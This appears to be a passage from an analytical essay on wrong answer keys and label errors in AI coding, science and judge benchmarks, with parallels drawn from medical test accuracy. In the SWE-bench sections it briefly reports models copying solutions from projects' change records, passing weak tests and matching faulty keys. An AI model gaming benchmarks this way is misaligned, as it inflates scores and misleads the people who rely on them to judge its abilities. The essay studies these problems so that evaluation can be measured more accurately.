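OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic tasks, and later audited it also, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and the researcher judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and identified 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

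This estimate covers the whole public set, so it gives a better idea of the overall error rate than the 59.4% does. However, the filter used records of failed attempts as clues, so it may have missed faults in tasks that models passed.

Some faults make a task easier to pass. According to the engineers, the most common fault in 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. These errors collect among the questions that models appear to solve, so an audit of failures alone won't find them.

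Models can also pass tests that reject most correct solutions. The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all of them could score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of them. It could have passed some because the tests were weak, and others by remembering or copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

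OpenAI had seen something similar in SWE-bench Verified, where its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the report did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the correct detail that this parameter first appeared around version 4.1 of the software. If models learn to match faulty keys in this way, their remaining misses will include fewer answer-key errors than the simple formula implies, and their scores will be too high.

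### GPQA Diamond's last missed questions

The best models now miss so few GPQA Diamond questions that a few answer-key errors could account for most of their misses. The top score in Vals AI's September 2026 rankings was 95.45%, or 9 misses out of 198 questions. If that model missed all 7 disputed questions that Recchia and colleagues set aside, they made up 78% of its misses. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 54%, missing about 90 questions, so the same 7 would have been only 8% of its misses.

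These experts accepted all but 7 questions, or 96.5% of the subset, and the best scores are now within about a percentage point of that share. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA clearly saturated in May, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. But the overall scores don't show which questions a model missed. A model could have matched the answer key on several of the disputed questions and missed sound ones.

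*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) found two questions in GPQA Diamond on which all seven of its model runs chose the same option and the key gave a different one. A hand check of three suspect questions included one of these two, and found independent support that its key is wrong. Of the other two questions checked, one was ambiguous and one listed the same wrong option twice, which makes guessing easier but leaves the key correct. According to the paper, agreement between models is a reason to review a key but not evidence that it is wrong, because models can share gaps in their knowledge or misread a question in the same way.

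*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) analysed 165 GPQA Diamond questions with the kind of statistical model that Paquin and Jain applied to MMLU. For 6 of the questions, the pattern of answers pointed to an option other than the keyed one. Weak models had answered almost at random, while stronger models agreed on the other option. The paper suggests that the stronger models chose plausible wrong options, which GPQA's writers had designed to mislead non-experts, but a wrong key would produce the same pattern.

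One of the six questions lists four common problems in genomics and asks which of them most often cause errors that are difficult to spot. The key includes two of the problems. The models add a third, a mismatch between files that label a chromosome with the prefix "chr" and files that leave it out. Whether this mismatch is difficult to spot depends partly on experience, so either answer might be defensible. The answers alone can't show whether the models are wrong, the key is wrong or the question is too loose, so an expert would have to decide.

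In other sets, the questions that every model misses include some that are obviously damaged. Nananukul and Kejriwal released 107 medical questions that all twelve of their models got wrong. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In another, a printing error has corrupted the keyed option, so no option is properly correct. In a third, two of the options are cut short, and the key says to check the pulse, while the models all chose to assess the patient and call for help. No clinician has confirmed that these questions are faulty, but difficult medicine doesn't explain a missing figure or a corrupted option. These errors probably arose when someone copied or converted the questions.

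But the key can be right even when nearly every model misses a question. Two of the statistics questions that nearly every model missed in *Beyond Accuracy* had wrong keys. The rest were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another exam question that the models hadn't seen. A person with the whole exam paper could have answered some of these, so the models missed those because of how the researchers presented the test.

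### Which causes the evidence can separate

The evidence for selection after release is good. Strong models have missed many faulty questions in programming, medicine and science, and the arithmetic explains why such questions collect among the misses. The evidence for selection before release is weaker. Models very likely matched wrong keys less often than right ones, in which case HLE's filter must have raised the share of wrong keys. But the size of the rise depends on what share of the submitted questions had wrong keys, which nobody knows. Auditors could estimate that share by checking a random sample of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter, as they stood before human review, and another of the attempts that the filter rejected.

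Unsettled knowledge can also be partly separated from the other causes. It can't explain a mistake about a published drug standard or a test that requires a function name the task never mentions, and it is unlikely to explain a wrong number in FrontierMath.

The effects of longer solutions and weaker checking are much harder to tell apart, because a longer solution gives the author more chances to slip and takes the reviewer longer to follow. FrontierMath's hardest tier had no more faults than its easier tiers, which counts against a simple effect of length but doesn't rule one out. An audit of the finished set can't separate the two effects, because different combinations of author errors and reviewer catches can leave the same error rate. A final rate of 19% could mean that authors got 19% of keys wrong and reviewers caught none, that authors got 25% wrong and reviewers caught 30% of those,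 or that authors got half wrong and reviewers caught about 77%.

Organisers could distinguish these cases by recording how many wrong keys their reviewers remove. If reviewers removed 7.5% of all submitted questions for wrong keys and a later audit found errors in 19% of the rest, the authors' original error rate would be

$$0.075 + 0.925\times 0.19 \approx 25\%,$$

and the reviewers would have caught 0.075/0.25, or 30%, of the errors. If they had removed almost none, most of the 19% would have come straight from the authors, with the review making little difference.

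## What wrong keys do to an evaluator's measured accuracy

The effect of wrong keys on an evaluator's score depends on how many reference labels are wrong and whether the evaluator makes the same mistakes as the key.

### When the errors are independent

Suppose an evaluator has true accuracy $a$ and a share $e$ of the reference labels is wrong. Suppose also that the evaluator is as likely to be right on a wrongly labelled case as on any other. There are only two possible verdicts, so on a wrongly labelled case the evaluator agrees with the label exactly when its own verdict is wrong. It therefore scores by being right on the soundly labelled cases and by being wrong on the rest:

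$$\text{measured} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

With $e = 25\%$, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 95% has a measured accuracy of 72.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 75% has a measured accuracy of 62.5%. The better evaluator still comes first, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. In general, the gap is multiplied by $1-2e$. A measured accuracy of 72.5% looks mediocre but is excellent here, because even a perfect evaluator would score only 75%.

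| Wrong labels | Evaluator truly at 95% | Evaluator truly at 75% | Gap in points | Cases needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 75% | 20 | 1× |
| 5% | 90.5% | 72.5% | 18 | 1.2× |
| 10% | 86% | 70% | 16 | 1.6× |
| 25% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 10 | 4× |
| 40% | 59% | 55% | 4 | 25× |

The last column is approximately $1/(1-2e)^2$, because the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. If the two evaluators judge the same cases and make mistakes independently, a team needs about 50 correctly labeled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and about 210 cases if 25% of the labels are wrong. When the two verdicts differ, exactly one matches the label, so a wrong label changes which evaluator is marked correct but not the number of cases on which they disagree.

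Giving each evaluator its own cases is worse. The number of cases each one needs then rises from about 46 to about 340, because scores near 70% vary more by chance than scores near 95%.

(The same algebra describes the reverse problem, in which an imperfect AI judge distorts the score of the model whose answers it grades, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works out.)

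### When the evaluator shares the key's mistakes

Independence is a convenient assumption, but often a poor one. Without it, the evaluator needs two accuracies: $a_s$ on soundly labelled cases and $a_w$ on wrongly labelled ones. Then

$$\text{true} = (1-e)\,a_s + e\,a_w, \qquad \text{measured} = (1-e)\,a_s + e\,(1-a_w),$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{measured} - \text{true} = e\,(1-2a_w).$$

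Measured accuracy is too high for any evaluator that is right on fewer than half of the wrongly labelled cases. In the example below, 25% of the labels are wrong. Evaluator A is equally accurate on correctly and wrongly labelled cases, while Evaluator B agrees with the wrong label on 80% of the wrongly labelled cases.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on soundly labelled cases | 90% | 80% |
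| Right on wrongly labelled cases | 90% | 20% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 65% |
| Measured accuracy | 70% | 80% |

With 25% of the labels wrong, evaluator B scores 10 points higher than A, even though B is worse on both kinds of case. Collecting more cases would only make the team more confident in the wrong winner. A leads by 10 points on the correctly labelled cases, and B matches the label more often by 70 points on the wrongly labelled ones. If $e$ is the share of wrong labels, these advantages cancel when $0.10(1-e) = 0.70e$, or $e = 12.5\%$. B comes first at any higher error rate.

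How often evaluators share a key's mistakes depends on where the mistakes came from. An evaluator will rarely make the same misprint or copying error as the key, so a good evaluator will be right on most of these cases and be marked wrong. A common misconception can instead earn an evaluator credit for a wrong judgment, because the question's author and the evaluator may both hold it. In HLE's question about drug ampules, for instance, an evaluator that relied on the slide that probably misled the author would endorse the keyed answer.

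Textbooks can have the same effect, since an oversimplification in a standard text will reach both the people who write questions and the models trained on that text. The most direct cause is training on the answer key itself, because an evaluator that has memorised a published key will match its errors as readily as its correct answers.

Evaluators may also share mistakes. LLMBar, a test set for AI judges, comes with the records of 44 evaluators, but *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) points out that these are a small number of models given different instructions. If many of them agree with a doubtful label, that supports the label less than agreement among the same number of independent evaluators would.

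### From a wrong key to a wrong label

When the key is wrong, a program that compares answers with it mislabels only two kinds of answer. It labels the correct answer wrong and the key's incorrect answer right, as in the stereoisomer question.

Let $k$ be the share of questions with a wrong key. On those questions, let $t$ be the chance that the answerer gives the truth and $m$ the chance that it gives the keyed mistake. The share of wrong labels is then

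$$e = k\,(t+m).$$

If 20% of the keys are wrong, an answerer that gives the true answer on 80% of those questions and the key's wrong answer on 5% produces $0.20 \times 0.85 = 17\%$ wrong labels. An answerer that gives the true answer on 20% of them and the key's wrong answer on 10% produces $0.20 \times 0.30 = 6\%$. The same keys therefore produce more wrong labels when the answerer is better.

Wrong keys also change which labels are wrong. The table below covers 1,000 answers from each answerer, assuming that each gives the true answer equally often whether the key is right or wrong.

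| | Strong answerer | Weak answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the truth | 80% | 20% |
| Gives the keyed mistake, if the key is wrong | 5% | 10% |
| All wrong labels | 170 | 60 |
| Answers labelled "wrong" | 350 | 820 |
| In fact right | 160 (46%) | 40 (5%) |
| Answers labelled "right" | 650 | 180 |
| In fact wrong | 10 (2%) | 20 (11%) |

A perfect evaluator's measured accuracy would be 83% on the strong answerer's answers and 94% on the weak one's. A team that updates its gold set with answers from a newer model could therefore see an evaluator's score fall even though neither the evaluator nor the key has changed.

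Overall accuracy doesn't show the worst effect of wrong keys. With the strong answerer, 46% of the answers labelled "wrong" are right, so a perfect evaluator would appear to accept that share of wrong answers. Someone deciding whether to trust the evaluator to catch a strong model's mistakes would probably look at this figure and conclude that the evaluator is useless.

The effect of a wrong key also depends on the question's format. If there are only two options, every answer is either correct or matches the wrong key, so the program mislabels every answer. With ten options or a free numerical answer, many wrong answers match neither the correct answer nor the key, so the program still correctly labels them wrong. If a question has two correct answers and the key lists one, the program mislabels only the answers that give the other.

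HLE offers a rough idea of the size of $e$ in practice. In the corrected version made by the team at Alibaba, about 26% of the text-only questions had a new wording or a new key. On these, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% with the corrections and 14.4% without them. If all of these questions had originally had wrong keys, and the corrected keys are right, the share of wrong labels on GPT-5.2's answers would have been about

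$$0.26 \times (0.525 + 0.144) \approx 17\%.$$

For Grok 4.1, a weaker answerer on this set, the same calculation gives 13%. Both figures are probably too high, because some corrections changed only the wording, not the key. But they also leave out any wrong keys among the questions the team could not settle. Still, 13% to 17% is above the 12.5% at which Evaluators A and B swap ranks.

### Errors inherited by test sets for evaluators

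Researchers who test evaluators often reuse old questions. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench with a procedure designed to turn any dataset with an answer key into pairs of responses, and they took its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* later also used official keys, from MMLU-Pro, GPQA and two other sets, to decide which answers were correct. If nobody rechecks the old key, its errors pass into the new labels.

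Each JudgeBench pair needs one GPT-4o response that matches the answer key, so a question with a wrong key can appear only if GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer at least once. If the other response is correct, the label is backwards, and an evaluator that chooses correctly is marked wrong. If the other response gives a different wrong answer, neither choice is right.

One JudgeBench question has this second fault. A hawk flying at 15 metres per second, 180 metres up, drops its prey, which falls along the curve $y = 180 - x^2/45$. The question asks how far the prey travels along the curve before it hits the ground. It lands at $x = 90$, so the distance is

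$$\int_0^{90}\sqrt{1+\frac{4x^2}{2025}}\;dx \approx 209.1 \text{ metres}.$$

The answer to the original calculus problem was 209.1. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a ten-option question with 198.7 as the key, although 209.1 was still among the options. JudgeBench uses the same key, and asks the evaluator to choose between a response that says 198.7 and one that says 202.7. Both are wrong, but the evaluator is marked correct for choosing 198.7, which is further from 209.1.

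Converting a question can also introduce an error. An MMLU question asks for the most common way that a virus kills a cell, and the keyed answer is that the virus triggers the cell's self-destruction. MMLU-Pro's makers used a language model to write extra options meant to be wrong, one of which is that the virus replicates until the cell bursts. Textbooks cite that mechanism about as often, so the ten-option version has two defensible answers. JudgeBench contains a pair of responses to this question, one giving each answer.

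These examples come from *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, which looked for wrong labels in seven question sets. Four of these sets test AI judges and *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training so that developers can reinforce the good ones. The audit gave the questions to 114 models and estimated each model's general ability. It then flagged each question where the responses were better explained by stronger models matching the label less often, rather than more often, than weaker ones.

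The audit excluded questions on which the models' answers were tied or on which all the models other than the reward models gave the same answer. It flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164 questions. The totals below are the sums of its counts for the parts of each set.

| Set | Questions analysed | Flagged | Share | Highest share in any part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7% | 14% (knowledge) |
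| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0% | 13% (chat) |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1% | 21% (precise instructions) |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5% | 32% (hard chat) |
| Three multiple-choice sets for answerers | 6,322 | 32 | 0.5% | 4% (GPQA Diamond) |

Flags were about 13 times as common in the four evaluator sets as in the three answerer sets. A flag only suggests that a label is wrong, because strong models can also agree on a tempting wrong answer. To check the flags, the researchers had GPT-5.4 weigh other models' arguments for and against each label. It judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or a matter of taste. It also faulted 3% of the unflagged questions, which would be about 550 more, so the counts above probably leave out many errors. But GPT-5.4 may share blind spots with the models whose disagreement raised the flags. The researchers read the most suspicious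 questions and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label when either response was acceptable.

Many of the bad labels came from the rules that the sets' makers used to decide which response was better, not from an older key. For some RewardBench pairs, the preferred response was the one that GPT-4 had scored higher. In one of these pairs, about business etiquette in Japan, the preferred response is a long list that includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, which is close to the reverse of the truth. The other response is short and accurate. An evaluator with GPT-4's apparent preference for length would get credit for choosing the long list, just as Evaluator B does.

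The hard chat questions in RM-Bench pair a short good response with a long one containing planted errors, to test whether evaluators prefer style to substance. But the short responses are sometimes too short to be useful. In one pair, which asks for an escargot recipe, the answer marked better is a one-sentence summary, and the answer marked worse is a full recipe with quantities and an oven temperature. RM-Bench also presents each pair in several styles, so a mistake in the original pair reappears in each version. These versions count as separate cases in the score, although they provide little separate evidence.

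On the audit's four sets for evaluators, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the labels flagged as suspect, compared with 38% for the other reward models. In a set where 10% of the labels are wrong, that difference alone would add 4 points to measured accuracy. The model ranks high on the public RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs drawn from public datasets, which may have included the test questions or their sources. They may also have chosen among versions of the model by their scores on these tests. The training data is not public, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened, or whether the model follows the same rules of thumb as the labels for some other reason.

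### Rankings after the labels are corrected

Small errors in measured accuracy can reorder evaluators whose scores are close. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* reports accuracies between 54% and 84% for the 32 judges whose verdicts come with JudgeBench, so neighbours in the ranking are on average about one point apart, which is three or four pairs out of 350.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, measured what happens to such a ranking when experts correct the labels. They took 640 cases from four datasets in which an evaluator has to decide whether a generated text is factually consistent with a source text. Two of the researchers re-examined the cases where a combination of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 disagreed with the original label, without being shown the label or the models' verdict. The share of wrong labels ranged from 6% to 21% across the datasets and was about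 13% overall.

The results for four of the nine evaluators are below. The ranks depend on how reliably each evaluator scored consistent texts higher than inconsistent ones. The last column, which is not in the paper, follows from the formula for the difference between measured and true accuracy, with $e = 13\%$ and the corrected labels taken as the truth.

| Evaluator | Rank before | Rank after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Implied accuracy on wrongly labelled cases |
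|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 with earlier training on similar tasks | 1 | 2 | 87% | 87% | About 50% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 2 | 8 | 76% | 73% | About 40% |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 1 | 73% | 83% | About 90% |
| PaLM 2 | 6 | 3 | 71% | 81% | About 90% |

DeBERTa-v3 and GPT-4 are real counterparts to Evaluators B and A, respectively. The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on other cases from the same four datasets, so it learned from labels with the same kinds of mistakes. It agreed with the wrong label on more than half of the mislabelled test cases. When the researchers reversed or removed the most suspect training labels, the trained models did better on the corrected test cases, which supports the explanation that DeBERTa-v3 had picked up the mistakes from its training data.

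DeBERTa-v3's fall from second to eighth is smaller by plain accuracy, which would put it sixth after the correction and leave the other version of DeBERTa-v3 first. GPT-4's rise is partly a result of the method, because the researchers changed a label only where GPT-4 and PaLM 2 together had disagreed with it. Any wrong label that those two accepted stayed in place. But the other general-purpose models, including Llama 3 and two versions of Mistral, also gained between 3 and 9 points of accuracy, so bias towards the two checking models can't be the whole explanation.

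Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found a smaller change with a larger collection. They tested evaluators on 1,749 cases from 14 datasets, each asking whether a document supports a statement. Reviewers examined the 344 cases where at least one of four AI models gave a different answer from the label and three AI judges approved that model's reasoning. They corrected 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all cases) and removed 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%).

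MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine even though its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 and overtook it. No other evaluator moved by more than one place, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first.

The ambiguous cases seem to have helped MiniCheck. It scored 30.9 against the original labels on those cases alone, while o1 scored 9.4. MiniCheck may have been better at predicting how annotators had settled unclear cases. Its creators also assembled the collection that supplied 11 of the 14 datasets, so its design may suit those datasets' labels. However, a case could reach the ambiguous group only if a general-purpose AI model had disagreed with its label, so other general-purpose models were bound to score badly there. Seo and colleagues left the four checking models out of the ranking for this reason, but models outside the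 four may make similar judgments. They also corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous cases in one step, so we can't tell from their ranking how much each change contributed.

Both studies would miss a wrong label that the checking models accepted. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that a pair of AI judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator identified in one part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs, but almost none of those in another set, ImageNet-A. If the AI models in the two fact-checking studies also missed many wrong labels, the corrected rankings could still be wrong.

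When few labels are wrong, correcting them makes little difference. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) compared two AI systems that judge answers to questions about videos. An AI grader labelled the answers by comparing them with a reference answer, and human annotators agreed with 97.6% of the labels they checked. One system led the other by 5.0 to 5.5 points with the original labels and by 5.7 points when human labels replaced them where available. The change is about what the formula for independent errors predicts, since 2.4% wrong labels should shrink a gap by about 5%. The lead was also 5.5 points on the videos whose reference answers both annotators confirmed, so wrong reference answers probably did not cause it.

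A careful reader can settle most of these cases by checking the document or the video. Seo and colleagues' reviewers needed about four minutes per case. Correcting the labels in a gold set built from HLE would require solving the questions again, and the share of wrong labels in such a set is probably several times higher than in the video test.

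## Measuring evaluators across easy and hard cases

Even with perfect labels, an evaluator's measured accuracy varies with the cases it judges. It may judge school arithmetic almost without error and research chemistry badly, so its overall score depends on the mix of cases in the gold set. Medical researchers found the same problem with diagnostic tests decades ago.

### Spectrum bias in medicine

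In 1978 two physicians, Ransohoff and Feinstein, examined why some new tests did very well in early studies and then disappointed doctors. Their examples were a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a possible sign of bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. One reason was that a study comparing obviously ill people with obviously healthy ones leaves out the doubtful patients whom doctors most want to test, so the test looks better than it is. They also warned that a test will look too good if its result influences the diagnosis used to judge it. Similarly, an evaluator gets undeserved credit when it shares the answer key's mistakes.

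*Spectrum bias* is the error of taking accuracy measured on one mix of easy and hard cases to hold for another mix. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) gives a real example, a dipstick test for urinary infections. Doctors at an emergency department and walk-in clinic estimated the chance of an infection in 366 adults before anyone ran the test. A laboratory culture then showed who was infected. The dipstick's *sensitivity*, the share of infected patients that it flags, was 92% among the 107 patients whom the doctors had thought likely to be infected, and 56% among the other 259. (The 56% is imprecise. Its printed 95% interval runs from 3% to 79%, though the 3 may be a misprint for 33.)

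Suppose 90% of the infected patients at one hospital have clear symptoms. The dipstick's overall sensitivity there is

$$0.9 \times 92\% + 0.1 \times 56\% \approx 88\%.$$

At a clinic where only 30% of infected patients have clear symptoms, the same calculation gives 67% for the same dipstick. In general, if group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the cases and accuracy in that group is $a_g$, overall accuracy is $\sum_g w_g a_g$.

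Accuracy varies between groups because many diseases have no sharp boundary. Doctors have to choose a cutoff, such as a fasting blood glucose of 7 millimoles per litre for diabetes. A small measurement error can put someone close to the cutoff on the wrong side of it but makes no difference to someone far away. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a test in two populations where 20% of people had the disease. The test correctly identified 85% of people with the disease and 95% of people without it in the population with many people near the cutoff, compared with 98% and 99% respectively in the population with few.

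Usher-Smith and colleagues also imagine a doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One study, which compared infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, reported that the test was right for 97% of each group. A study in the general population found that it detected 72% of infections and was negative for 92% of uninfected people. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the hospital figures, but 50% based on the population figures. A doctor who relied on the hospital study would prescribe many unnecessary antibiotics.

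### Gold sets with few hard cases

People who build gold sets have good reason to prefer easy cases, because the labels are quick to check and annotators agree on them. They may also remove contested cases, as Seo and colleagues did with 159 ambiguous ones in their fact-checking collection. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but leaves out many of the cases an evaluator is most likely to get wrong. Medical researchers do something similar when they recruit ill and healthy people separately. According to the textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, they often end up with people whose condition is clearer than ordinary patients'.

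Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect of removing unclear cases. They ran several antibody tests for the COVID-19 virus on blood samples from 856 residents of a German county, and compared the results with a laboratory measure of how well each sample neutralised the virus. The cut-off for a positive sample was 20. They then repeated the comparison without the 241 samples that scored between 1 and 100, leaving only clear positives and clear negatives. The sensitivity of the four main tests rose by 2 to 10 points and came close to the manufacturers' own figures. The researchers had fixed the range in advance and ran the comparison only once, so they didn't choose the range to exaggerate the effect.

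The same arithmetic applies to evaluators. Suppose an evaluator's true accuracy is 98% on easy cases, 90% on moderate ones and 70% on hard ones, and all the labels are correct.

| | Easy | Middling | Hard | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix in the gold set | 80% | 15% | 5% | 95% |
| Mix in actual use | 20% | 30% | 50% | 82% |

A team that knows the accuracy in each group can recalculate overall accuracy for any mix of easy and hard cases. But if this gold set has 400 cases, only 20 are hard, so the margin of error on the 70% accuracy for hard cases is about 20 percentage points either way.

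### Label errors that grow with difficulty

Adding hard cases to the gold set would correct the balance of easy and hard cases, but it may also add more wrong labels. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman list spectrum bias and errors in the reference diagnosis as separate sources of bias. Both can occur together in a gold set made from expert questions.

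Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong in the easy group, 10% in the middle group and 25% in the hard group. These rates are illustrative, since the evidence that errors rise steadily with difficulty is mixed. The table compares two evaluators. The steady one is right 95% of the time in every group, whether or not the label is correct. The declining one is right on 94%, 90% and 85% of the correctly labelled cases in the three groups, but it agrees with 80% of the wrong labels.

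| Group | Wrong labels | Steady evaluator, true | Steady evaluator, measured | Declining evaluator, true | Declining evaluator, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 95% | 93% | 93% | 94% |
| Middling | 10% | 95% | 86% | 83% | 89% |
| Hard | 25% | 95% | 72.5% | 69% | 84% |

The steady evaluator's measured accuracy falls about 21 points between the easy and hard groups, although its true accuracy doesn't change. The declining evaluator's true accuracy falls 24 points, but its measured accuracy falls only 10. Anyone who looked only at measured accuracy would conclude that the declining evaluator is less affected by difficulty.

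A measured score of 72.5% on hard cases is therefore difficult to interpret without the label error rate. If every label is correct, the score is the true accuracy. If the evaluator is equally accurate on rightly and wrongly labelled cases, its true accuracy is 78% when 10% of the labels are wrong, 87.5% when 20% are wrong, and 95% when 25% are wrong. Knowing the error rate isn't enough if the evaluator might share the key's mistakes, because measured and true accuracy can then differ by as much as the error rate in either direction. With 25% wrong labels, a score of 72.5% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%.

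The problem is much smaller if the answer key's error rate is the same in every group and its errors are independent of the evaluator's. An evaluator that is equally accurate in every group would then get the same score in each, and with 10% of labels wrong, a real decline in accuracy would look only a fifth smaller than it is.

### Breast biopsies

Few studies observe case difficulty, expert disagreement and evaluator accuracy together. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) did so for pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, they gave 115 practising pathologists in eight US states 60 biopsies each, with one slide per biopsy. They sampled the study's 240 biopsies at random within each diagnosis from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont, but included more of the difficult diagnoses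 than a pathologist would normally see.

The reference labels came from three internationally recognised specialists in breast pathology. Each read all 240 slides without knowing what the others had decided. They agreed unanimously on 180 (75%) and settled the other 60 by discussion at day-long meetings.

There were four possible diagnoses. Tissue that is "benign without atypia" has no worrying cells. Atypia means abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) means abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Invasive cancer has spread into the surrounding tissue.

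| Panel's final diagnosis | Biopsies | Agreement of panel members' first readings | Agreement of the 115 pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 91% | 87% |
| Atypia | 72 | 80% | 48% |
| DCIS | 73 | 97% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 97% | 96% |
| All | 240 | 90% | 75% |

The pathologists did worst on atypia, where the individual specialists also disagreed most with their panel's consensus. The specialists' agreement figures are inflated because each had a vote in that consensus. The pathologists also rated the difficulty of every slide they read. They agreed with the consensus on 81% of the readings they rated easier and 62% of those they rated harder.

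Wrong reference labels can't easily account for all of the drop to 48%. Suppose the pathologists' true accuracy on atypia was 96%, the same as their agreement with the panel on invasive cancer. At least half of the panel's atypia diagnoses would have to be wrong for agreement to drop to 48%. An error rate that high is unlikely because the specialists' first readings differed from the final diagnosis only 20% of the time, although all three specialists could follow the same questionable convention. Much of the drop is therefore probably because pathologists recognise atypia less accurately, or at least less consistently, than invasive cancer.

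It is harder to say how much of this is real. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' diagnoses. On 17 biopsies, the panel was divided at first and then chose a different diagnosis from the participants' most common one. When the researchers used the participants' diagnosis instead, or left those biopsies out, the results changed little. But those biopsies are only 7% of the set, so relabeling them could have raised overall agreement by at most 7 percentage points.

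The study also shows how much measured agreement depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. Pathologists across the US were frustrated that its results seemed to suggest that nearly a quarter of diagnoses might be wrong, according to CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*. In *Variability in Pathologists’ Interpretations of Individual Breast Biopsy Slides*, Elmore, Nelson and colleagues (2016) later estimated the effect of this variability in the wider population by combining the same readings with the frequency of each diagnosis among US women in their fifties, most of whose biopsies are benign. Agreement rose from 75.3% to 92.3%, as The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports.

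But the easier mix made one diagnosis less trustworthy. In the test set, the panel agreed with 74% of the atypia readings. In the population estimate, it would agree with only about 38%, and more than half of the women with this diagnosis would have it downgraded to benign. The pathologists mistook about 10% of the benign slides for atypia, which produces many false alarms when benign biopsies greatly outnumber the rest. Similarly, an evaluator that flags wrong answers could score well overall on a mostly correct set of answers even if most of its flags are false alarms.

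### Two AI judges on olympiad problems

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level math problems. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, released a cleaned version, Omni-MATH-2, and used it to compare two AI judges. A mathematician read every problem statement twice, edited 647 of them (14.6%), and tagged 247 as unsuitable for comparison with an exact answer, for instance because they asked for a proof or needed a missing picture, which left 4,181. Nobody systematically rechecked the answer keys, partly because some of the hardest problems have no established correct answer.

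Five AI models answered the problems, and two judges graded the answers using the answer key. The judges were Omni-Judge, a small model that the Omni-MATH team had trained for this purpose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Because both had the key, the comparison mostly tests whether they can recognise equivalent answers, which is easier than judging without a key.

The table shows how many points higher or lower each model scored under Omni-Judge than under GPT-5 mini. Ballon and colleagues divided the problems into quarters using the difficulty ratings that came with the original set.

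| Problems | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek v3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | −2.5 | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.3 | −1.5 |
| Second quarter | −3.9 | −4.7 | −4.7 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Third quarter | −5.7 | −5.9 | −8.7 | −1.6 | +1.1 |
| Hardest quarter | −6.7 | −9.7 | −12.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 |

The choice of judge changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro came first under GPT-5 mini, with 89.9%, and third under Omni-Judge, with 83.4%.

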